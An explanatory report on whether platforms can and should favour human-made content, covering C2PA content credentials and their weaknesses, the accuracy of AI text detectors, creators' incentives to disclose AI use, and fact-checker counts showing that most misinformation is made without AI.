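|---|---|---|---|
| Has the picture changed since signing? | No | No | Yes |
| What signed it? | A camera | A camera | Yes, unless someone misused the key |
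| When did the camera record the picture? | Today | Three years ago | Only if the camera's clock was right |
| Does the picture show today's flood? | Yes | No | No |

An origin rule that accepted a camera's signature as proof of human work would treat the two posts alike. The caption "our high street this afternoon" is in the post but not in the signed file, so changing it cannot break the signature.

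The credential could still help to expose post B. If B's manifest includes the correct capture date and the platform displays it, a viewer can see that the picture is three years old. Ordinary photo metadata is easy to edit, and Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone changes an unsigned date to make a past catastrophe look current. Changing a signed date, however, breaks the signature. The person behind post B can still get around this by posting a screenshot, which has no credential. Whether that looks suspicious depends on how many honestly posted pictures also lack one.

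### Why a missing credential means little

At present, nearly all of them do. Young and colleagues list the Google Pixel 10, the Leica M11-P and a few Canon and Nikon models among the cameras and phones with built-in signing. As of 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. In February, C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. The two figures measure different things, since companies can say they follow the standard without passing the programme. Neither shows what share of the pictures in a feed carries a credential.

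Many files that start with a credential lose it. Screenshots don't include the original file's credential, and exporting a picture from a program that removes metadata can delete it. Some social networks remove metadata, including the credential, when people upload files. They have a good reason to do so, because metadata can reveal where someone lives or the serial number of their camera.

Plain text has had the least coverage. In January, Young and colleagues wrote that signed metadata worked only for text in formats such as PDF and Office documents. Version 2.3 of the standard added plain text files that month, but a retyped or paraphrased copy still lacks the manifest. The AI-drafted safety guide (post C) could carry a credential as a PDF, but if a neighbour typed its advice into a local group, that post would not have the credential.

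Bayes' rule shows how much a missing credential should change a viewer's mind:

odds that a picture is misleading, given no credential = prior odds × P(no credential | misleading) ÷ P(no credential | honest)

As an invented example, suppose 2% of honest flood pictures carry a credential and no misleading ones do. A missing credential then raises the odds that a picture is misleading by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, which is hardly worth acting on. If 80% of honest pictures carried one, the factor would be 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. A missing credential could therefore become informative where almost everyone signs their pictures.

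C2PA's deployment guidance advises readers to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". This suits the organisations it addresses, which can require their suppliers to sign content. In a public feed, it would cast doubt on almost everything, including the resident's photograph if she owned an older phone. Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as signing spreads. They warn that this could discredit legitimate recordings made where no signing tools were available, such as a bystander's video of human rights abuses.

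### What platforms show

Even a credential that survives the upload may be hard for viewers to find. Young and colleagues compared five platforms using one image from Microsoft Designer, an AI image tool, which attached a credential on 17 February 2026. LinkedIn automatically displayed a Content Credentials icon that opened the provenance details when clicked. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the AI label appeared after the uploader had opted in to it, so it was the uploader's own disclosure, which the credential was supposed to make unnecessary.

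This comparison of displays used a single image, but it shows that a shared file format guarantees little about what viewers see. It does not measure how often each platform keeps credentials, or show what the four platforms would have displayed if the uploader had said nothing.

California's AI Transparency Act, as Young and colleagues described it in January, will require large platforms from January 2027 to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones sold in the state must give users the option to record such data. Young and colleagues warn that unsigned photo metadata also follows widely adopted standards, so a platform might comply with the Act's wording by displaying dates and sources that anyone could have edited.

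### Watermarks, fingerprints and high confidence

Two other techniques can reconnect a file with a credential it has lost. An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the picture or sound that software can detect. It can survive a screenshot and hold an identifier that points to a stored copy of the manifest, but it can hold little data, and skilled attackers can remove or forge it. A fingerprint is a number computed from the content so that similar pictures get similar or identical numbers. A service stores fingerprints in a database with the manifests and searches for a match. This method doesn't require embedding anything in the picture, but two different pictures can share a fingerprint, so a person may need to check the match. C2PA calls a credential that software can recover in these ways a Durable Content Credential.

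Young and colleagues worked out which combinations of these techniques deserve confidence. They considered media that an online service had created and signed, with a watermark, a fingerprint and a stored manifest, and listed 60 possible combinations of results from checking them. Some reflected attacks and others ordinary errors, such as a database failing to respond. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all of those came down to one of two situations:

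- The manifest is present, its signature comes from a trusted signer, and the hash matches the file.
- A watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

Both require an exact match. If a platform resizes a picture, the watermark may survive and lead to the right manifest, but the hash will no longer match, and software can't use it to determine whether someone resized the picture or removed a person from it. Young and colleagues rate this result as low confidence, and a fingerprint match alone as lower still. They recommend that public tools consider displaying only high-confidence results, and that companies consider giving forensic investigators access to the weaker ones.

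High confidence here means that the file is the one the signer signed and that the statements are the ones the signer made. Young and colleagues add that if Microsoft's own online service both generated and signed an image, Microsoft can also affirm that the statements are accurate, because it controlled the whole process. A camera or laptop offers less assurance, since its owner may be able to alter the software that writes the statements. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline devices cannot give high-confidence results without a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. They find the problem manageable on current phones and especially hard on personal computers.

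Platforms that want to favour human work have a problem, because provenance technology currently gives the strongest support to the claim that a particular company's online service generated a file. There is weaker support for the claim that a person took a photograph, which depends on the security of a device in that person's hands. A missing AI credential doesn't show that a person made the file either, because people can strip credentials and many open-source models never add them.

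### When the signals are reversed

Young and colleagues also describe reversal attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Someone who wanted to discredit photograph A could use an AI tool to change an insignificant patch of sky, and the tool would truthfully record that AI had modified part of the image. A platform that reduced this record to the label "AI" would in effect tell residents that the flood was fake, and an origin rule would also demote the photograph.

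They propose showing more of the record, including the original picture and the region that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit mattered. A yes-or-no label doesn't give viewers enough information to judge that, and it also depends on how each software maker classifies its tools. When a photographer used AI-based selection tools in Adobe's Lightroom to recover a dull sky, the credential listed colour, cropping and drawing edits but did not mention AI. A Pixel 10 photograph edited with Google's Magic Eraser, among other tools, carried the code for a composite that includes AI-generated material. The distinction is defensible, since selecting a sky adds nothing to the scene, but a ranking rule based on the credential would rely on Adobe's and Google's classifications.

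An attacker can also do the reverse, stripping the record from an AI image and using a stolen certificate to sign it again as a camera capture. If the theft is known and the trust list is current, a careful validator will reject the signature or warn about it. Otherwise, even a validator that shows only high-confidence results may present the image as a photograph. Young and colleagues recommend updating trust lists promptly and issuing certificates that reflect each device's actual level of security. C2PA has begun to define such levels, but in January it had no guidance on how platforms should display them.

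### Protection against impersonation

Despite these limits, a signature makes it harder to pass off a forgery as the work of a known source. Suppose the town council signs its flood notices, and someone circulates a fake evacuation order under the council's name. The forger can copy the logo but can't produce the council's signature, so a resident or newsroom that expects one can tell the fake from a real notice. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against the converse problem, claims that a real image is fake.

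For this to work, viewers have to know whose signature to expect, and C2PA's own list mostly shows which products are acceptable signers. The standard also allows a validator to let its user keep a private list of trusted signers, which the specification compares to an address book. A local newspaper could add the council's certificate to its list after confirming it by telephone. Editing software can also attach a person's identity. For the Leica photograph, Adobe's software recorded a name that LinkedIn had confirmed, and LinkedIn had relied on Clear, an identity-checking company that had seen the person's passport. The name is only as reliable as each of those checks, but most posts offer far less evidence of identity.

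Critics doubt that the system is ready for this role. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a summary of a longer technical study, Golaszewski (2026) calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, which are among the uses where impersonation does most harm. The disagreement is partly about timing, since Young and colleagues also want stronger devices, better-maintained lists and continued attempts to break the system. A newsroom can already treat a good signature as one piece of evidence and telephone the source to check. A feed that ranks millions of posts automatically can't telephone each source, so it needs stronger assurance from the signature or other evidence about the source.

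Recognising a source in this way doesn't depend on whether a person or a model made the content. The council's signature on its AI-drafted safety guide would be as useful to residents as its signature on a photograph, because both identify who answers for the contents. A signature is also useful when it comes from an account with a history of false reports, because a ranking system could use it to connect each new post with that history.

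## How reliably can a platform tell whether AI made something?

When a post has no signed record of its origin, a platform must rely on software that classifies the content, reports from users, or disclosure by the poster. The best text classifiers are now very good at distinguishing prose written entirely by a person from prose written entirely by a model. They are much less consistent on text that people and AI produced together, which is a common use of AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) cites usage data in which nearly two-thirds of writing-related exchanges with ChatGPT involved changing text that the user had supplied.

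### How text detectors work

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was. A language model can assign each word a probability, given the words before it. Perplexity summarises how hard the N words of a text were to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | preceding words))

If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Language models tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Newer commercial detectors such as Pangram are neural networks trained on large collections of human texts and AI-written counterparts. Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also produces more false positives, which are human texts that the detector marks as AI-generated.

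In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven early AI detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to the dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text easier to predict. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

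That finding concerns detectors from 2023, and later work suggests that the bias is avoidable. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that Liang and colleagues used a small dataset and that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Many social media posts are shorter than that.

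The choice of detector still matters a lot. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native authors and on professionally edited versions of them. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. They did not test the leading commercial products, but a platform that picked a poor free detector could easily repeat the failure of 2023.

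### Purely human and purely AI text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in genres from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching passages from each of four AI models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1% to 3% of the AI ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 0.7% of the human passages, and an older open-source detector flagged 95%. Accuracy fell on passages under 50 words, where Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews.

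They suggest choosing a detector by first setting a policy cap, the highest acceptable false positive rate, and then comparing how much AI text each product catches within that cap. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) reports a larger test, using 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model simply asked to judge each text, both caught 97% of the fully AI-generated documents. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Pangram flagged none as AI and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the research group Epoch AI got similar results with the June 2026 versions of three detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages by established writers, while Originality.ai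 flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the AI passages generated with a basic prompt.

These false positive rates mostly come from old texts, because researchers can be sure that people wrote them without AI. Some of these texts may have been in the detectors' training data, and people may write differently now. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram flagged none of the original research abstracts from 2013–15 but 15% of those from 2023–25. Some of the recent authors probably used AI, but nobody knows how many.

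Detection is also harder when someone tries to avoid it. Epoch AI gave models five samples of an author's work and asked for a new piece in the same style. The three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results, and about a quarter or more of the scientific passages. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written and AI-refined abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4%. Saha and colleagues used the same company's humanizer on AI-written peer reviews, and Pangram still labelled 45% of them as AI and 48% as mixed. The two tests used different texts, software versions and settings, so neither gives a rate that a platform could expect in its own feed.

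### Text that people and AI wrote together

Saha and colleagues asked AI models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity of peer reviews that scientists had written by 2017, without changing the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI, 75% as human and the rest as mixed. GPTZero labelled 3.4% as AI but only 10.5% as human, so the two products disagreed about whether a typical polished review was human or mixed. When a model expanded a reviewer's main points into a full review, Pangram labelled 93% of the results as AI, although the main judgements were the reviewer's.

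Karr and colleagues got much higher figures when they asked a model to improve the prose of 642 abstracts and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The difference between 3% and 64% probably reflects how much the models rewrote. Saha and colleagues told their models to preserve the content and discarded reviews that grew too long, whereas Karr and colleagues allowed freer rewriting. When Saha and colleagues loosened their instructions, the models sometimes added new points, and Pangram labelled about 20% of the reviews as AI.

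The table shows Pangram's results across these tests.

| Test | Version | Human texts | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | AI-polished human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 2025 | 1,992 passages | 0% | 1–3% | Not tested |
| Saha and colleagues | 3.0 | Peer reviews, 2013–17 | 0% | Up to 3% | 3% |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 3% | 64% |
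| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 495 passages | 0% | 0%, or 10% with style imitation | Not tested |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 9,687 documents | 0% | 3% | Not scored |

Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on polished text because their datasets and Pangram define AI text differently. The datasets label any text that has passed through a model as AI, even in a set where the model typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram labels text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain level.

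Detectors can also mislabel the AI-written parts of a mixed document. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a magazine article that openly included passages by ChatGPT. Pangram classified the article as 93% human and marked some of the ChatGPT passages as human with high confidence. In related trials, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. These trials are too few to establish an error rate, but they are a reason to be cautious about a score for a single paragraph.

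### LinkedIn's 94%

LinkedIn's classifier looks for generic posts, which the company treats as slop, rather than for AI text. According to Entrepreneur, editors and content managers labelled thousands of posts as generic or original, usually with several people reviewing each post, and LinkedIn trained its models on those labels. The company says the system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time in early tests. The Next Web points out that LinkedIn hasn't published a false positive rate. Without one, outsiders can't work out how many of the posts it demotes are actually generic.

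Suppose a feed contains 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 are slop. At 94% detection, the system catches 1,880 of them and misses 120. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 80 of the other 8,000 posts, so 4% of all flags are wrong. With a rate of 10%, it wrongly flags 800 posts, and 30% of all flags are wrong. In general:

share of flags that are wrong = F(1 − s) ÷ [F(1 − s) + Ds]

Here, s is the share of posts that are slop, D is the detection rate, and F is the false positive rate. The result depends heavily on s. If only 200 of the 10,000 posts were slop, the system would catch 188 of them, and even a 1% false positive rate would add 98 wrong flags, about a third of all flags.

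The 94% could also be the system's overall accuracy. The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* says LinkedIn "correctly tagged generic content 94 percent of the time", which most naturally describes the detection rate. If it meant overall accuracy, the system would make 600 mistakes on the 10,000 posts. All 600 could be missed slop, which would affect readers, or all could be good posts that LinkedIn demoted, which would affect their authors.

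### Pictures, video and reports from users

To identify AI-made pictures and video, platforms often look for marks that AI tools leave in the file. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some labels were missing because of the AI tools. Meta's generator, for example, did not seem to attach Content Credentials, one of the marks platforms look for. The standards body IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, so the system can work when both the AI company and the platform cooperate.

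Platforms also label human work as AI. *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026) reports that TikTok labelled some of Nikolai Savic's cooking videos as AI-generated, although he had edited them himself. Savic, who has five million followers on TikTok, said this damaged his reputation. Sekwenz argues that people in his position need an explanation of the label and a way to appeal.

Users could in principle catch what software misses. Jabarian and Imas note that people with expertise in AI can recognise its writing, but there are too few of them to check a whole platform. Sekwenz warns that ordinary users may be unable to identify AI content reliably, and that some may deliberately make false accusations. After the flood, opponents of a higher wall could report every post in favour of it as slop. A classifier trained on such reports may repeat their errors. User reports have played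 little part in the European Union so far. Platforms acted on their own initiative in 98% of the 153 million restrictions they filed under "Synthetic Media".

### Where assistance becomes generation

More accurate detectors would not help when "Did AI make this?" has no yes-or-no answer. A nurse may write a post in Tagalog and have a model translate it. A student may accept a program's grammar corrections, or rewrite an AI draft until few of its sentences remain. Even the eyewitness photograph of the flood (post A) probably went through some automatic processing, since phones commonly combine several exposures and remove noise before the owner sees the picture.

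Desai and colleagues partly address this problem by asking separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. The answers can differ, because a model may write up a person's ideas, as it did for the nurse, or a person may retell a model's. Most models are worse at detecting AI ideas retold by a person. When people had written up a model's story ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. A site for human storytelling might care most about ideas, while one worried about too much identical prose might care about wording.

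Estimates of how much AI content a platform holds depend partly on how much AI use a post must show to be counted. Shibu reports that Pangram classified 41% of LinkedIn's long public posts as entirely AI-generated, while Originality.ai found more than moderate AI use in 81% of the public posts it sampled. The two companies also examined different posts. LinkedIn disputes both findings but has not published comparable figures.

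European law also has to draw a line, which for Sekwenz depends on whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content". Noise reduction, automatic subtitles and colour correction may fall below the legal threshold. Face-swapping, beauty filters and extended backgrounds are harder to classify and need finer categories than "real" and "fake". The amount of AI processing is a poor guide, because software might adjust every pixel of photograph A without changing what it shows, while a small edit that removed a stranded driver could mislead residents.

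No text classifier can determine whether a text qualifies for the law's exemption for human review. The AI-drafted safety guide (post C) may have the same wording whether or not the local official read it, in which case even a perfect detector would give it the same score.

### Why people conceal AI use

The official knows whether she checked the guide, so asking her would avoid the problem. However, self-disclosure depends on people telling the truth even when it may hurt them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) says the reliability of self-declared AI labels depends on social enforcement, because false declarations are easy to make. It also notes that disclosure can harm a creator's reputation, although a study it reviews found that labels did not significantly affect reported engagement.

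Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, analyse these incentives with a formal model. Viewers value labelled content less, and they lose further trust in creators whom the platform catches hiding AI use. The platform can also impose a penalty, but its detector is imperfect. A simplified version of the creator's choice is to conceal when:

chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught < cost of disclosing

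As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a post would get 1,000 views without an AI label and 900 with one. The platform catches 30% of concealed AI use, and getting caught is as bad for the creator as losing 500 views. Concealment then has an expected loss of 150 views, against 100 for disclosure, so disclosure is the better choice. If the platform adds an origin rule that halves the views of labelled posts, disclosure loses the creator at least 500 views and concealment becomes the better choice. The rule therefore weakens creators' incentive to disclose AI use, even though it depends on that disclosure.

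The platform could restore the incentive with a harsher penalty, which in this example would have to exceed about 1,670 views. That penalty would also apply to creators whom the detector wrongly accused. Wu and colleagues find that mandatory disclosure is the platform's best policy only when AI content is moderately valuable and moderately cheaper to make. In their model, disclosure also lowers creators' total earnings and can suppress high-quality AI content once the technology is advanced. These results are theoretical, so they show the direction of the incentives but not their strength.

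People who disclose AI use may also differ from people who don't. An official who labels the safety guide as AI-drafted exposes it to demotion, while the person who made the fake dam-collapse video (post D) has good reason not to label it. If the detector misses the video, an origin rule demotes the guide but not the video.

Identity verification establishes who holds an account, but it doesn't show whether AI wrote what they post. LinkedIn says it has verified more than 100 million members, according to The Decoder, but a verified consultant can still paste in a chatbot's essay without reading it. Verification does let readers know who is responsible if the essay is wrong.

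## How much misinformation do people make without AI?

A platform that could identify every AI-made post would still have to deal with the false posts that people make without AI. Fact-checkers' records give the best available idea of how many there are. According to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), fact-checkers in the European Union and Norway published 1,525 articles in September 2026, and 235 of them (15%) were about content created or altered with AI. Most of the other 85% concerned falsehoods that an origin rule would not affect.

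### Monthly counts in Europe

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) is an EU-funded body with a network of fact-checking organisations. It collects its figures through a monthly questionnaire, and 35 organisations in the EU and Norway contributed for September.

The AI share has gone up and down with the news. It was 16% in December 2025, a record at the time, according to EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Is on the Rise* (2026). It reached 20% in January 2026 and again in March, for which EDMO's *Disinformation About the US–Israel War on Iran* (2026) counted 338 such articles out of 1,690. In April it fell to 14%. EDMO's *Orbán's Fall Sends Shockwaves in Disinformation's European Ecosystem* (2026) suggests it fell because there was no new crisis as big as the earlier ones and because OpenAI had discontinued its video-generating app, Sora. The share fell again in May, to about 11%,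 then rose to 15% in June, which EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes mainly to a craze for AI-generated clips of football fans. After another drop in August, it was back at 15% in September.

AI fakes should have been most common in March, because the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran and people everywhere wanted pictures. The war was the subject of 665 of the month's articles. EDMO doesn't say how many of those involved AI, but only 338 of the month's articles on all subjects did, so at least 327 of the war articles (49%) dealt with falsehoods in which the fact-checkers recorded no use of AI.

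These figures are based on counts of articles, so a fake seen by a few thousand people counts as much as one seen by millions. They also probably overstate the share people made without AI, so the 85% is best read as an upper limit. AI-generated pictures often have visible faults or a watermark, but a false paragraph copied from a chatbot looks like any other, and a fact-checker has little reason to ask who wrote it.

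### Flagged posts on X

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, counted posts instead of articles. They studied 82,076 misleading posts on X from between January 2023 and January 2025. Each carried a Community Note, a correction written by users that X displays once raters with differing views find it helpful. Using a language model to classify the notes, they found that 6,024 posts, or 7.3%, had at least one note describing the content as AI-generated. When three people compared 100 pairs of posts, their judgements largely matched the model's results.

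The AI posts averaged 40% more views than the others and drew about 10% of all views in the sample. Differences in subject, format and account explain some of that gap, but with those held constant, AI posts still got 12% more views and 16% more reposts. The study is observational, so it can't show that AI origin caused the difference, but it suggests that counting items understates AI's share of what people see.

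AI's share also varied by subject. Health was the topic of 11% of the other misleading posts but only 4% of the AI ones. These percentages imply that AI accounted for less than 3% of all the flagged posts about health, compared with about 13% of those about entertainment. A rule based on origin would have done very little about false medical claims, even though accuracy matters more in health than in entertainment.

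A model rated 77% of the AI posts as having low believability, compared with 62% of the rest, and tended to rate the AI posts as less harmful. I expect both results would be different today.

 The data end in January 2025, and AI images and video have become both more common and more convincing since then.

### Britain, two wars and a worldwide tally

*Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that staff suspected AI in four of the checks they published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, though it warns that this wasn't a rigorous count. By October 2026, Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) put AI-generated false content at "nearly a quarter" of everything the charity checks.

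*Ballistic Fakes*, by the Israel Internet Association (ISOC-IL), covers 592 fact-checks by 50 organisations in 15 languages about the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. About a fifth of the fake content was AI-generated, according to The Jerusalem Post, and 90% of that AI-generated content served the Iranian side, compared with 72% of the false content overall.

The Associated Press reported in *It’s International Fact-Checking Day. Refresh your AI identification skills* (2026) that researchers identified an unprecedented number of misleading AI-generated images when war returned in February 2026. Even with a record number of AI fakes, their share of misinformation could stay well below half if people were also posting more old photographs and invented reports.

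The highest share of claims involving AI comes from ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which found AI in 1,229 of 3,876 fact-checked claims from around the world between January and July 2026.

| Count | Period | Sample | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drolsbach and colleagues | January 2023 – January 2025 | 82,076 misleading posts on X | 7% |
| ISOC-IL | War of June 2025 | 592 fact-checks, 15 languages | About 20% |
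| EDMO | March 2026 | 1,690 articles, EU-wide network | 20% |
| ImageWhisperer | January – July 2026 | 3,876 claims worldwide | 32% |
| EDMO | September 2026 | 1,525 articles, EU and Norway | 15% |
| Full Fact | Reported October 2026 | The charity's own fact checks | Nearly 25% |

The rows don't form a trend, because each count is based on a different selection of material. EDMO's September figure is less than half of ImageWhisperer's for the first part of the same year. But AI doesn't account for most of the falsehoods in any of the counts, even in wartime.

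### Earlier findings and what has happened to them

In *AMMeBa* (Dufour et al., 2024), human raters spent two years labelling the images in a large sample of published fact-checks. AI-generated images were rare until early 2023 and then increased quickly. Simple methods, above all real images in a false context, still made up the majority when data collection ended in November 2023. Full Fact's numbers show that the growth has continued. AI is still in the minority, but EDMO doesn't sort the remaining cases by technique, so we can't tell from its figures whether false context alone still accounts for more than half.

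Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide. They found no deceptive intent in half of them, and argued that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. AI has since become an ordinary campaign tool. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, EDMO recorded deepfake videos of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and an AI-generated picture of a huge crowd supporting the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about cost still applies to the crowd picture, since an old photograph of a different rally would serve the same purpose. It is weaker for the stream of videos that pro-Russian accounts posted on TikTok in March, in which invented soldiers speak to the camera, because making them without AI would have required actors and uniforms.

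*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the best-known study of how falsehood spreads, predates generative AI. It followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 and found that false stories spread faster and further than true ones. Automated accounts sped up both kinds equally, so the difference came from people's choices about what to share. Those accounts were mostly simple programs, so this result may not hold for today's bots, which can write their own posts and hold conversations. The study also examined who spread the stories rather than who made them, and people can make a fake popular whether a human or an AI created it.

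### How people mislead without AI

Post B, the old flood photograph presented as today's, puts a false caption on a real picture. One of the five most widespread false stories in Europe in June 2026 did the same with footage that supposedly showed Albanians protesting against a property development by Jared Kushner, the US president's son-in-law. Some of it showed football supporters in Poland and Spain, according to a fact-check that EDMO cites. In the Iran war, people passed off old photographs as scenes of destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh. EDMO's *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026) explains that military censorship had made real footage scarce, leaving room for substitutes. Real footage of a flooded town is also scarce for the first few hours, when anyone can find an old photograph with a search engine and post it instead.

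People also falsely claim that real footage was made with AI. In March, people did this with footage of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to argue that he was dead. The story became one of the month's most widespread false claims.

Selective editing leaves out the part of a recording that would change its meaning. In 2010 the American commentator Andrew Breitbart published an excerpt from a speech by Shirley Sherrod, an official at the US Department of Agriculture, in which she seemed to admit withholding help from a white farmer. She lost her job before the full recording showed that she had told the story to explain how she overcame that attitude and helped him. Media can also misrepresent what someone said without cutting the recording. Before Hungary's election, pro-government media presented an interview with Ukraine's ambassador as if he had threatened to destabilise the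 country, according to EDMO.

False numbers are even easier to produce, because they need no picture. In June 2026 a claim circulated that Germany was investing €233 million in housing construction in Ukraine, although it had promised no such sum. Other numbers are real but misrepresented. One story said Ukraine planned to bring in 4.5 million workers from Asia and Africa, but the figure came from an estimate of how many workers the country would lack.

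Some false claims are persuasive because of who makes them. A viral post in March 2026 quoted Michael Yeadon, whom it described as a vice president of Pfizer, as saying that Covid-19 vaccines had killed 17 million people. EDMO points out that Yeadon ran a research division unrelated to vaccines and left the company in 2011. The figure came from a widely discredited analysis that had failed to show that vaccines caused the deaths. Yeadon's Pfizer title gave the number an authority that an anonymous chatbot wouldn't have.

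High office has a similar effect. In April, Orbán suggested without foundation that explosives found near a gas pipeline in Serbia were evidence of Ukrainian sabotage. Around the same time, an AI-generated picture showed him agreeing with the presidents of Russia, Turkey and Serbia to protect the pipeline. An origin rule would have lowered the picture's ranking but not the accusation's, though the accusation came from a head of government and was probably more consequential.

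### A share is not a rate

These counts measure AI's share of falsehoods, so they don't show that human-made posts are less accurate than AI-made ones. If people write most of the posts in a feed, they can write most of its falsehoods even if they are very careful. A ranking rule should be based on how often AI-made posts are false compared with human-made ones.

The two are related by a simple formula. Let s be AI's share of the false posts in a feed, and q its share of all the posts. Then:

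P(false | AI-made) ÷ P(false | human-made) = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [(1 − q) ÷ q]

With s at 15%, as in EDMO's September count, the answer depends entirely on q:

| AI's share of all posts (q) | How often AI posts are false, relative to human posts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 times as often |
| 15% | Equally often |
| 40% | About a quarter as often |

In the middle case, demoting every AI post would catch 15% of the falsehoods, the same as demoting 15% of posts at random. In the top case, this rule would do much better than chance but still miss 85% of the falsehoods. The fact-check count is consistent with all three cases.

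Nobody has a reliable value of q for a whole platform. Pangram's estimate that AI wrote 41% of LinkedIn's long public posts covers only one kind of post on one professional network. Combining it with a share of falsehoods from other sites would be a mistake, because q and s have to come from the same feed.

The value of s is uncertain as well, because fact-checkers don't choose their cases at random. They have reasons to prefer AI fakes, which are vivid and often easy to disprove. The Jerusalem Post reports that many of the fakes in the June 2025 war could be exposed through leftover watermarks, detection software or a search for earlier copies. If fact-checkers were twice as likely to take up a false AI post as a false human one, a measured share of 15% would correspond to a true share of about 8%. If they instead overlook a lot of AI-written text, the measured share will be too low. Community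 Notes have the same problem, since they cover only what users notice and agree on.

### Human origin as a filter for truth

Human origin is a poor filter for truth because it lets through too many falsehoods. Taking the counts at face value, a perfect rule against AI content would have caught 15% to 20% of the falsehoods that European fact-checkers handled in most months of 2026 for which EDMO published a figure, and nearly a quarter of Full Fact's. Real detectors would catch fewer. A platform that treated the remaining posts as reliable because people made them would be endorsing recaptioned photographs, misleadingly cut speeches and invented statistics.

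AI origin is more informative for pictures and video that are presented as records of a news event. The AI-generated videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet, which were among September's most widespread false stories, resemble post D. A generated video can't be a recording of a flood, even when the flood is real. X's policy on war footage targets this kind of content. In March 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that users who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days. The rule applies only when the use of AI is undisclosed, so it allows openly labelled reconstructions.

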